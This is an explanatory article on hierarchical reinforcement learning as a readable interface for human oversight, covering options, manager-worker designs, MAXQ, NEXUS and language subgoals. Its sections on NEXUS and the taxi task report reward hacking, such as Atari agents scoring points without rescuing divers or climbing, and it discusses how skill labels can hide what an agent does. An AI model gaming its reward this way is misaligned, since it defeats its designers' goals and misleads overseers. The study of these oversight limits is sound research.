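# Hierarchical reinforcement learning as an interpretable interface for human oversight

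## What is hierarchical reinforcement learning, and what would an overseer need from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent makes decisions on two or more levels. A high-level policy chooses among skills, which are behaviours that each run for many time steps, such as "open the cupboard". A low-level policy turns the chosen skill into primitive actions, the smallest actions the agent can take in one time step, such as a single motor command. An agent without skills follows a flat policy, which picks every primitive action directly.

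The same structure may help an overseer, the person who follows, judges or corrects the agent. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, suggests that skills could serve as an interpretable interface between people and AI systems. Its example is a robot finding its way through a building. An observer would learn little from the forces at the robot's joints, but could follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and object if one of them is wrong. The survey also warns that not all hierarchical algorithms produce behaviour that people can interpret. Whether people can interpret it depends largely on where the skills come from and what the agent does while each one runs.

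### From motor commands to skills

A household robot might take two minutes to fetch a mug from the kitchen for someone in the living room. If it issues ten motor commands a second, it will issue 1,200 over the trip.

Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent is in a state s, which covers everything relevant about the situation: where the robot stands, how its joints are bent, whether the cupboard is open. The agent takes an action a. The environment responds with a number, the reward R, and with a new state s′, which it draws with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its aim is a high return G, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

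Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot earns a reward of 1 when the person takes the mug and 0 at every earlier step, it has to learn which of 1,200 commands contributed to the reward.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines the option, the standard formal version of a skill. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. After each action, the termination condition β gives the probability that the option ends in the new state; if it doesn't end, π selects another action. In the paper's example, an option to open a door has an initiation set of states in which a door is present, a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and a termination condition that is met when the door is open.

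Five options are enough for the mug. The durations below are invented, but they add up to the two minutes.

| Skill | May start when (I) | Ends when (β) | Time | Motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | the robot's hand is empty | the robot stands at the cupboard | 40 s | 400 |
| Open the cupboard | the closed door is within reach | the door stands open | 15 s | 150 |
| Grasp the mug | the mug is within reach and the hand is empty | the hand holds the mug | 15 s | 150 |
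| Carry it back | the hand holds the mug | the robot stands beside the person | 40 s | 400 |
| Hand it over | the person is within reach | the person holds the mug | 10 s | 100 |

An overseer can use the termination column to interpret an option's ending. If "open the cupboard" can end only when the door is open, its ending is evidence that the door is open. Designers often add a time limit as well, so that a robot does not keep pulling at a jammed door. If the option ends because time ran out, that is not evidence that the door is open, and an overseer who sees only "finished" on a display cannot tell which happened.

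The high-level policy μ chooses an option o in state s with probability μ(o | s). Because options can last for different lengths of time, these choices form a semi-Markov decision process, in which a decision can take any number of steps, rather than an ordinary Markov decision process. Sutton and his co-authors prove that this holds for any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, provided each option runs until it terminates. The proof is short. A semi-Markov decision process needs states, actions, an expected reward for each action in each state, and a well-defined joint distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. The options serve as the actions, and the environment and each option's π and β determine the rest.

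Standard learning methods therefore carry over. In Q-learning, a common one, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return it can expect if it starts option o in state s. Suppose the option ends k steps later in state s′, after collecting discounted reward r. The agent then moves its estimate towards

r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′),

where the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. For the mug, the agent now has five decisions to evaluate instead of 1,200. The update uses where the option started, where it ended, how long it took and what reward it collected. How the robot moved in between enters only through those quantities. Methods of this kind, as Sutton and colleagues put it, view each option as "an indivisible, opaque unit". An overseer who reads only the list of skills is in much the same position.

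The paper shows a benefit and a drawback of options on a small grid of four rooms. When each option led to a doorway and the goal was also a doorway, a planner had a complete optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. With single-cell moves, correct values had spread only two cells from the goal by then. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, and the planner needed the single-cell moves as well. A fixed set of skills can also rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, where a more flexible low-level policy could have succeeded.

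### Managers and workers

In the other main design, the high-level policy sets a target for the low-level policy to reach. This design dates back to 1993, when Dayan and Hinton described a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. Later researchers often call the high-level policy the manager, the low-level policy the worker, and the targets subgoals.

Two principles govern the feudal design. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, even a mistaken one, and withholds the reward for failure, even if the failed attempt happened to serve the manager's own goal. Under "information hiding", each level works only with the detail its own choices need, and a higher level does not learn how the level below satisfied a command. Managers do need to know when a command counts as satisfied and roughly how much effort it took.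 In a 32-by-32 maze, this system was slower than flat Q-learning at first but later found its way much faster, and the same pattern recurred after the goal was moved.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a modern version called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Every c time steps the high-level policy issues a new goal g, a desired change in the position and orientation of the robot's body and limbs. At each step the worker's reward is

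−‖s + g − s′‖,

the negative distance between the state that the manager asked for and the state that the robot reached. The reward from the environment goes to the high-level policy alone. Applied to the mug, a HIRO subgoal would be a row of numbers: base forty centimetres forward, elbow twelve degrees up. Software can draw that pose on a screen, but the drawing does not show whether the robot is reaching for the mug or for the glass beside it.

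The two designs thus give an overseer different things to read. An agent usually has only a few options, so a person can name each one once. If the agent learns its options from reward alone, they may not be worth naming, because options can shrink to single steps or one option can take over the whole task, a failure called option collapse. Goal-conditioned agents have one low-level policy and an unlimited number of possible subgoals, so the overseer has to be able to read the subgoal itself.

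Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the subgoal passed from the high level to the low level may be a subtask in words, a two-dimensional path, an image of the goal or a motion command. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses words. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", then produces the matching movements. It has cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in tasks of 10 to 15 minutes. π0.5 is a close real-world counterpart of the mug robot, although it shares hierarchical reinforcement learning's two-level structure more than its training method, since vision-language-action models typically learn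 by imitating demonstrations.

### What the overseer sees

An overseer who watches the mug robot's motor commands gets a new row of numbers every tenth of a second, and nobody can read 1,200 rows in two minutes. A slow replay would solve only part of the problem, because the overseer also needs to know which skill is running to tell whether a command is correct. Sutton and colleagues point out that options for picking up and putting down an object may call for different actions in the same state. When the robot's fingers are around a mug just above a shelf, for example, they should close if the robot is picking the mug up and open if it is putting it down.

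At the level of skills, the overseer gets five short lines, one every 24 seconds on average. The ratio of actions to skills is consistent with real designs. The simulated household robot in *PAIR* (2026) runs at 30 action frames a second, and the experimenters query its high-level planner every five seconds, or once every 150 frames.

The lines are also useful after something goes wrong. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot that keeps both its current subtask and its memory of the task as visible text, which people can match to failures in the robot's actions. If the mug ends up broken, this log narrows the search from 1,200 commands to the 150 that ran under "grasp the mug".

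### Why researchers built hierarchies

In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues list three core benefits of hierarchy for a learning agent. Exploration improves because an agent that commits to "go to the kitchen" reaches places that random motor commands would almost never reach. Credit assignment becomes easier because there are fewer decisions to evaluate. Transfer becomes possible because an agent that can open a cupboard for a mug can also open it for a plate. Readable logs were not the field's main purpose, and the survey treats interpretability separately, as a benefit "of a different character". Its overview table rates fifteen families of methods on the three core benefits but not on interpretability.

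Experiments suggest that even the core benefits of hierarchy are narrower than they look. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied four simulated tasks in which hierarchical agents succeeded and flat agents made almost no progress. When the team trained a flat agent on experience a hierarchical agent had gathered, it performed about as well as the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks, provided its training used rewards summed over several steps. Most of the advantage had come from exploration, and the team then designed simpler exploration methods that made flat agents competitive.

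This weakens the assumption that developers will build readable hierarchies anyway because hierarchies perform better. A flat policy can in principle always match the best hierarchical one, and better exploration closed most of the gap on these tasks. When a developer can get the performance without the skills, readability has to justify the extra work of building them.

According to Saulières (2026) in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, hierarchical reinforcement learning was originally meant to improve performance and generalisation, not to explain a policy. However, 12 of the 20 hierarchical works in that review focus on interpretability.

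### What oversight involves

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an interface that makes overseers feel well informed without reducing harm has failed. It may even do damage, since poor designs can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

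The mug robot's overseer does four things. They follow what the robot is doing now ("it is opening the cupboard"), predict what it will do next ("it will reach for a mug"), judge whether that is right ("the blue mug is cracked"), and intervene by stopping the robot or sending it to another shelf. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires similar abilities. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can monitor their operation, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

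*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of the available remedies), control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button does not work. The last two conditions depend more on the person than on the machine, but design can affect them. For example, the paper mentions overseers whose minds wander because their job is so uneventful.

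### Four tests for a skill interface

Knowledge and causal power are the conditions that a hierarchy of skills might help to meet. For that, the interface has to pass four tests:

1. A person can read the skill's name.
2. The agent's behaviour matches the name.
3. Whatever the overseer cares about shows at the level of skills.
4. The overseer can act on it in time.

Readability is the easiest of these to check. "Open the cupboard" is readable, as are most subtasks that a model writes in plain language, but HIRO's rows of joint positions are not. Some subtasks fall in between, such as "Grasp the mug", which is clear English but doesn't specify which mug if the cupboard holds six, and the overseer may want to know that.

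A name that passes the second test is faithful, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a name will be. The triple ⟨I, π, β⟩ doesn't include a name, and the agent would behave the same if someone swapped the labels "open the cupboard" and "grasp the mug" on the overseer's screen. In the feudal design, too, Dayan and Hinton stress that sub-managers need not at first "understand" their commands. A command's meaning to a sub-manager is simply its effect on the sub-manager's choices, which change during training. Nachum and colleagues had to correct for this in HIRO, because a goal that once produced one movement could later produce another. Their method replaces the goals in old records with ones that would make the current low-level policy repeat the old movements. This works well for training, but it doesn't correct the beliefs of an overseer who learned last month what a command does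 and may now be wrong.

The third test is about coverage. Suppose the robot opens the cupboard by wrenching the door and knocking a glass off the shelf. The skill has ended correctly and its name was accurate, so the overseer sees the same five lines as after a careful job. This gap is deliberate in the feudal design, where information hiding keeps higher levels from seeing how lower ones carry out a command. Details can also get lost on the way down. In Black and colleagues' model, the movements depend on the current subtask and on what the robot senses, not directly on the person's original instruction. If someone asks for a mug and adds that the baby is asleep, the request for quiet affects the robot's movements only if the high level includes it in the subtask. One possible remedy builds on the feudal design, in which managers receive some measure of a command's cost. A robot could likewise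 report the force it used on the door, or how close it came to a person, next to the name of each skill, but someone would have to decide in advance which quantities matter.

Skills look most promising on the fourth test, time. Research on automated driving gives a rough idea of how long people need to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite an earlier review of 25 studies in which drivers needed 2.96 seconds on average to take back control, with values from 1.14 to 15 seconds. At ten commands a second, a robot would issue about 30 commands during the average response. During the slowest, it would get through nearly all of "open the cupboard". These drivers were already sitting at the controls, so someone half-watching a robot from the sofa may well take longer. In their own analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues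 found that people took over sooner when a sound or vibration alerted them and when they were not busy with a visual task.

Three seconds is too long to save a mug that has slipped from the robot's hand, since it hits the floor in less than half a second. It is short enough to stop "grasp the mug" before the fingers close on the cracked one, provided that the skill's name appears when the skill begins. A skill interface therefore helps most with mistakes that are visible in the choice of skill, and least with mistakes in how the robot carries it out. Even when the choice of skill reveals the mistake, the overseer can intervene only if the agent is slow enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight is hard to ensure when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. A software agent could finish five well-named skills in under a second, before its overseer had time to read the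 names.

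## What happens when people define the skills in advance?

The simplest way to get readable skill names is to have a person write them before training. Designers have built agents this way since the 1990s. Some write only the names, while others also write the conditions under which a skill ends, the reward that teaches it, or the rules for choosing between skills. An overseer can later read everything the designer wrote. However, the agent cannot improve on what the designer fixed, so a badly chosen set of skills limits its performance.

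### Subtasks arranged like a program

In the MAXQ method, a programmer divides a task into a tree of named subtasks, and the agent learns how to carry out each one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; journal version 2000) explains the method with a taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi must collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and drop them at another. The top-level task, Root, calls two subtasks, Get and Put. Get calls Navigate with the passenger's square as its target, then the primitive action Pickup. Put calls Navigate with the destination as its target, then Putdown.

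The programmer gives each subtask a test for when it is over, a list of the actions and further subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward used only in training to rank the ways the subtask could end. While the agent runs, it keeps the active subtasks on a stack, as a computer does with subroutines. When the taxi is driving to a passenger on the red square, the stack might contain Root, Get, Navigate(red) and North. Dietterich designed the stack to run the program, but it would also make a good display because it shows the current action and the reasons for it.

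The tree also breaks down the agent's estimate of its future reward. If subtask i calls a child a in state s, the value of doing so is

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a),

where V is the reward the agent expects while a runs, and C is the reward it expects after that, until i is complete. In Dietterich's example the passenger is one square away, every action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. The situation is worth 10 in total: −1 for the move north, 0 for the rest of that drive, −1 for the pickup and +12 for everything afterwards. Each number belongs to a named part of the job, so a person could see which part the agent expects to be expensive.

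### Names without definitions

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) studied how much of the work of writing those tests and pseudo-rewards a designer can skip. In one environment, a crafting game modelled on Minecraft, each task came with a "sketch", a short list of names such as "get wood". The agent received no definitions of the names and earned a reward only when it finished the whole task. It had one neural network for each name and used that network wherever the name appeared. At each step the network chose either a primitive action or a STOP action, which passed control to the network for the next name on the list.

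The names acquire meaning because tasks share them. Making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so the network for "get wood" has to learn something useful for both. After training, the agent with one network per name completed 89% of tasks, compared with 47% for a method that discovers its own options from reward and 49% for a single network that read the whole sketch. On two tasks that neither sketch-based agent had practised, the agent with one network per name had a completion rate of 77% when it received the sketches, compared with 1% for the single network.

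Andreas and colleagues take the 77% as a sign that the networks had learned what their names suggest. The evidence is good but indirect, because if a workbench always came next, a "get wood" network that also walked halfway to the workbench would earn just as much reward.

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) gave each named task its own reward. Their agent also worked in Minecraft, and people chose the order in which it learned its tasks: first finding a block of a given colour, then getting one, then putting one down, and finally stacking two. Each task had a two-word name, and at each stage the new policy could give the older policy any instruction the older one had already learned. For example, the agent carried out "stack blue" by issuing "get blue", "find blue" and "put blue".

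This structure helped the agent cope with new situations. The researchers trained one agent to get a block in a room with no other blocks, then added others as distractions. It still fetched the right block 94% of the time, while a flat policy's success rate fell to 29%. But when they tested the full agent in a larger room, its success at stacking fell from 96% to 61%. The instruction was "stack blue" in both rooms, so a person reading it would have had no warning that the skill had become less reliable.

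An overseer could still spot some problems from the record of instructions. For example, when the agent failed to find a block on the first try, it issued "find" again, which could be read as a sign of trouble. But the record has gaps, because at every step a learned switch decides whether the agent gives a named instruction or takes a primitive action, which has no skill name for an overseer to read. The agent needs primitive actions because no sequence of "find" instructions will pick up a block.

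### Planning with named skills

In *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), an expert wrote down in a formal logic what each subtask requires and what it changes. A standard planning program then put the subtasks in order, and neural networks learned to carry them out. The main test was the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, fetch a key and open a door. The best solution takes more than 200 primitive actions, and the player earns no reward before reaching the key. The expert named six locations, which led to 13 subtasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. A hand-built perception program checked which of the expert's descriptions were true of the screen. A subtask could start when one description was true and ended when another became true.

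Klissarov and colleagues point out that options resemble Hoare logic, a 1969 system for proving programs correct. Hoare logic describes a command by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterward, much as an option has an initiation set and a termination condition. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a person can read both conditions, but the checks on them are only as reliable as the perception program that performs them.

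The system also tracked its success rate on each subtask. If a subtask succeeded in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts, the high level received a penalty for choosing it, and the planner searched for another route. The agent learned 10 of the 13 subtasks and used seven in its final plan. One of the others reached 90% success and then fell back to zero. The agent reached the maximum of 400 points after about 1.5 million samples of experience, while an earlier hierarchical method did not do so reliably even after 2.5 million. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final plan is optimal among plans made of these subtasks if the high-level learning converges. The proof does not cover how well the networks carry out the subtasks.

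A readable plan can also show when an agent drops part of its job. In another test, a taxi could earn 10 points by picking up a coupon, and the researchers lowered the passenger-delivery reward in steps of five points. From the eighth step on, the agent only collected the coupon. This was the best policy for its reward, but an overseer who cared about the passenger would have seen that the plan left out the delivery.

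Another design makes the low-level skills readable. *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses short programs as the skills and trains a high-level policy to choose among them. The method searches for programs that are effective, different from each other and able to work together. An overseer can read each skill line by line, but the reason for choosing it is hidden in the learned policy. The group's earlier system, *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023), also uses a learned function to switch between readable programs.

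### How NEXUS works

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) present NEXUS, a system in which neural networks carry out the skills and the choice between skills can be readable. They tested it mainly on two Atari games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, and on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out.

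For the Atari games, the team gave the language model GPT-4o the game's manual and a description of the data available to the agent. The model proposed a list of skills, a reward function for each skill and rules for choosing between them. People then corrected all of these. The final version for Seaquest has three skills: fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing.

At each time step, the agent goes through the following steps:

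1. It receives a list of the objects in the game, with their positions and other properties, instead of the raw image.
2. The high-level policy chooses a skill.
3. That skill's neural network chooses a primitive action.
4. All the skills learn from the result, including those that were not in control. Each one uses its own reward function.

The separate reward functions keep the skills distinct. The surfacing skill gets no reward for shooting a shark, so training doesn't push it toward becoming a second fighting skill. In Seaquest, flat agents mostly learned to shoot, while the NEXUS agents learned all three skills more evenly.

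The team built three versions of the high-level policy. In the neural version, a network estimates how much each skill will add to the game score and picks the best one. In the symbolic version, the agent follows fixed rules, which for Seaquest are:

- If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if there is a diver to collect, rescue the diver.
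- Otherwise, fight.

In the mixed version, rules limit which skills are available and a network chooses among them. The rules always allow the agent to fight. They allow it to rescue a diver if there is one to collect, and to surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board.

The symbolic and mixed rules look similar, but an overseer can predict more from the symbolic ones. When oxygen is low, the symbolic agent always heads for the surface, whereas the mixed agent may stay down and fight. The mixed agent chose to surface in about 70% of the time steps in which its rules allowed it. When the researchers replaced the network's choices with random picks among the allowed skills, results dropped in both Atari games, so much of the mixed agent's ability comes from the decisions its rules leave open.

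NEXUS chooses a skill again at every time step, whereas the mug robot lets each skill run to its end. So if a NEXUS agent switches from rescuing to fighting, it may have picked up the diver, or an enemy may have come close.

### How much is there to read?

To show that rules about skills are easier to follow than rules about actions, Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with NUDGE, an older system whose logical rules select primitive actions directly. One NUDGE rule makes the submarine fire to the left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is on its left at the same depth. The complete policies for Seaquest compare as follows:

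| Policy | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column is the average number of conditions a person would have to check to work out a decision. The symbolic version has four possible paths through its rules, which take one, three, four and four checks, or three on average. This average treats all paths as equally common, which they are not in a real game.

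The comparison favours NEXUS because it includes all of NUDGE's decisions but only the top level of NEXUS's, which leaves out the neural networks that steer and shoot. Because the network's final choice adds no checks, the mixed version even gets a better result than the symbolic one, although its behaviour is harder to predict. A high-level policy without any rules would need zero checks and would be the hardest of all to understand. The figures do show that a person can read the symbolic rules quickly. Finding out whether people understand the agent better as a result would take a user study, which Emunds and colleagues leave to future work.

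### Higher scores and better goals

Agents often find ways to earn reward that their designers did not intend, a problem called reward hacking. In Seaquest, an agent can collect points by shooting enemies without rescuing the divers. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her child at the top of the screen, but an agent can earn points by staying near the bottom and boxing monkeys. Emunds and colleagues therefore measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals as well as the score. They also tested the trained agents on versions of the games that a person would find easier, with enemies or other threats removed.

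The table shows average results. PPO and PQN are standard methods for training flat neural agents, and BlendRL combines action-level logical rules with a neural policy.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo score | Level completed | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
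| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

All three versions of NEXUS did better than the flat agents on the manual's goals. In Kangaroo, the neural version had a much higher average score than the other two but got less far up the level. Chasing points may have distracted it from the goal, though its score varied enormously between runs.

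Readable rules explain only part of the improvement, which comes largely from knowledge that people and the manual supplied. In the symbolic version, the high-level policy does not learn from the game score. People decided when the submarine should fight and when it should rescue divers, so the agent can't learn to give up on the divers to gain points. The separation into skills also seems to matter. When the researchers gave flat agents the same skill rewards, combined in three ways, those agents still tended to concentrate on one skill and did much worse overall.

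The simplified games show more clearly what the rules contribute. In Seaquest without enemies, both flat agents and the neural version of NEXUS scored zero. The symbolic agent collected more than three times as many divers as before, because its rules send it to rescue divers whenever no enemy is close. The mixed agent improved much less, probably because it can choose to fight at any time and its network had learned to do so often. In Kangaroo, however, every version of NEXUS did worse without the threats, and the symbolic agent declined the most.

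NUDGE and BlendRL got further than NEXUS in Kangaroo, and BlendRL also collected more divers in Seaquest. Emunds and colleagues attribute these results to the detailed knowledge people had built into those systems' rules. Skill-level rules are shorter and take less work to write, but they don't always produce the best behaviour.

Predefined skills also add little when the task is simple. In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, NEXUS used skills called "move up" and "avoid crash". These amounted to little more than pressing one button or none, so an overseer could have read the button presses directly.

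### What remains hidden, and what people must check

Emunds and colleagues describe three levels of decreasing transparency in NEXUS. The choice of skill is the most transparent, because in the symbolic version a person can trace every choice to one rule. The skills' goals come next, written as readable reward functions. The networks' choice of actions is the least transparent. An overseer can find out why the submarine is surfacing and what it was trained to achieve by surfacing, but not why it swerved left on the way up.

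Even the top level depends on accurate information about the game. In the main experiments, the software gave the agent a correct list of objects. The researchers also simulated a faulty detector that missed 10% of objects and got positions slightly wrong. When they added these errors only after training, all the agents did significantly worse in Seaquest, although the symbolic and mixed versions still rescued a fair number of divers. When the errors were also present during training, NEXUS did only slightly worse. In Kangaroo, the errors sometimes improved performance, perhaps because they made the agents explore more.

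People also had to correct the language model's code. One function in its draft for Seaquest was supposed to count the divers on board. It subtracted the number of divers in view from six, so if no divers were in view, it would return six, as if the submarine had collected them all. The function had a clear name, but a person had to read the code to see that it was wrong. The final version uses the game's own count.

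Other changes were matters of judgement. The researchers dropped one skill from each Atari game, rewrote several rewards and changed the order of some rules. For Crafter, they wrote all the skill rewards themselves. They also had to define words like "close". In Seaquest, an enemy is close if it is less than 40 pixels away, but an overseer who reads "if an enemy is close, fight" may have a different distance in mind.

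### What a fixed set of skills costs

Suppose the mug robot is in a kitchen with two doors. It has the mug and has to run "leave the kitchen" followed by "go to the person". The near door is 5 seconds away, but the route from there to the person takes another 35 seconds. The far door is 10 seconds away, and the rest of the route takes only 18 seconds. The robot could also hand over the mug through a serving hatch in 15 seconds, but none of its skills uses the hatch.

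Dietterich's work distinguishes three standards for judging what the robot does:

| Standard | Meaning | The robot's choice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Each skill is the best way to do its own job, given the skills below it | Near door | 40 s |
| Hierarchically optimal | The whole policy is the best that the given skills allow | Far door | 28 s |
| Optimal without restriction | The whole policy is the best that the primitive actions allow | Serving hatch | 15 s |

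MAXQ is designed to meet the first standard. If the robot learns "leave the kitchen" as a separate task, it learns to take the near door because that is the fastest way out. This saves 10 − 5 = 5 seconds on the way out but adds 35 − 18 = 17 seconds later, so the robot loses 12 seconds overall. Dietterich gives a similar example with a robot crossing from one room to another on a grid.

A designer can fix this by giving the skill pseudo-rewards that reflect the value of each door. If the robot loses one point per second, the values would be −35 for the near door and −18 for the far one. The robot would then compare a total of −40 with −28 and choose the far door. But the designer has to know these values in advance, and they change when the person moves to another room. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly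 and is not always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

Another solution is to give the skill more information. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that a designer can make relevant facts, such as the destination, parameters of a subtask. "Leave the kitchen" would become "leave the kitchen for the living room", and the robot could learn a different exit for each destination.

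The designer could also split the skill into two, "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". According to Dietterich, the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality does not arise if each subtask can end in only one state. The high-level policy would then choose the door, and an overseer could see that choice and object to it. This makes it the most useful solution for an overseer, although it lengthens the list of skills.

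None of these changes would lead the robot to the hatch. It would need a new skill or permission to use primitive actions between skills, as the planner does in Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid. Dietterich notes that options may slow learning down when primitive actions are also allowed. Primitive actions would also give an overseer the same problem as Shu and colleagues' agent, which sometimes acts without giving a named instruction.

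The less efficient robot is easier to predict, however, because a recursively optimal skill does not depend on what comes next. Dietterich values this independence because different tasks can share the skill and because the skill can ignore irrelevant facts, as the taxi can ignore the passenger's destination while driving to the pickup. The independence may also help an overseer. Someone who has seen the robot leave by the near door can expect it to do so again from the same spot, whereas a hierarchically optimal robot might use either door for the same named skill, depending on where it is going next.

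The agent loses little when every way of finishing a skill is about equally good for the next one. If both kitchen doors opened onto the same hallway, taking the nearer one would hardly matter. In the taxi task, the agent loses nothing, because Get always ends with the passenger on board at the pickup square.

Defining skills in advance causes serious problems when a skill with a single name can end in ways that have very different consequences. "Grasp the mug" might end with the robot holding the handle or the rim. If the robot is handing someone a mug full of hot tea and is holding the handle, the person has nothing safe to hold. Predefined skills can also cause serious problems when the task needs something that none of them provides, because more practice with the existing skills will not help.

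A designer also has to ask how well the agent would do without the hierarchy. In Andreas and colleagues' maze environment, the sketches always gave a route that worked, though a shorter one may sometimes have existed. A flat agent would be free to find the shorter route, but it might never learn to reach the goal. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, a flat policy still could not handle the full set of tasks after four days of training.

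## Can ordinary language be the channel between the two levels?

The mug robot could not use the serving hatch because nobody had written a skill for it. If its high-level policy could send any English sentence to the low-level policy, it could send "pass the mug through the hatch" without anyone adding a new skill to a list. But someone would still have to teach the low-level policy how to carry out the instruction.

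Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, argue for using ordinary language as the space of subgoals. A sentence about a movement leaves out nearly all the visual and physical detail, which simplifies the high-level policy's choices, but language can still express the vast majority of goals that matter to people. Examples are also easy to collect, because someone with no training in robotics can type "pick up the red block".

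### Choosing from a list of sentences

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent to push coloured objects around a simulated scene. A program generated the instructions from templates. Some were phrased as questions, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the low-level policy had to make the answer yes. It earned a reward of 1 when its action made the instruction true, and 0 otherwise.

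HIRO's subgoals each specified one exact pose. A sentence is less specific, since many different arrangements can put a ball behind a sphere. But it is hard to measure how close a scene is to satisfying a sentence, so the agent gets no reward for coming close. The team addressed this by relabeling failures. If the agent misses its target but happens to leave a red cube in front of the sphere, the method stores the attempt as a success at an instruction that describes the red cube's position.

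The high-level policy learned separately. It picked one of 80 sentences, or 240 in a more varied version of the scene, and the low-level policy followed each one for five steps. Jiang and colleagues used a list because it is hard to teach a policy to write coherent sentences through reward. In one task, the agent earned a reward only when the objects met ten conditions at once. The language agent solved all three main tasks, and a flat agent solved two. HIRO and a method that learns its own options from reward made no real progress on any of them.

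The form of the messages mattered as well as their content. The researchers gave another low-level policy a numerical code in place of each sentence. The codes contained the same information but did not preserve the way words combine. The agent completed about 21 instructions per episode with sentences, compared with 6 with codes. The researchers then trained both versions without any instruction that had "red" in its first half, and tested them on instructions that did. The version that read sentences still completed 8 per episode, while the version that read codes completed fewer than 1.

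This is encouraging for oversight, because the readable format itself made learning easier. However, the method relied on a program that could check whether any sentence was true of the scene, which is easy in a simulation but much harder in a real kitchen.

### Written orders in a strategy game

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. They built a strategy game in which players gather resources and raise armies, and had people play it in pairs against a computer opponent. One player, the instructor, typed orders but could not control the units. The other, the executor, controlled the units and was supposed to carry out the orders, even if they seemed unlikely to win the game.

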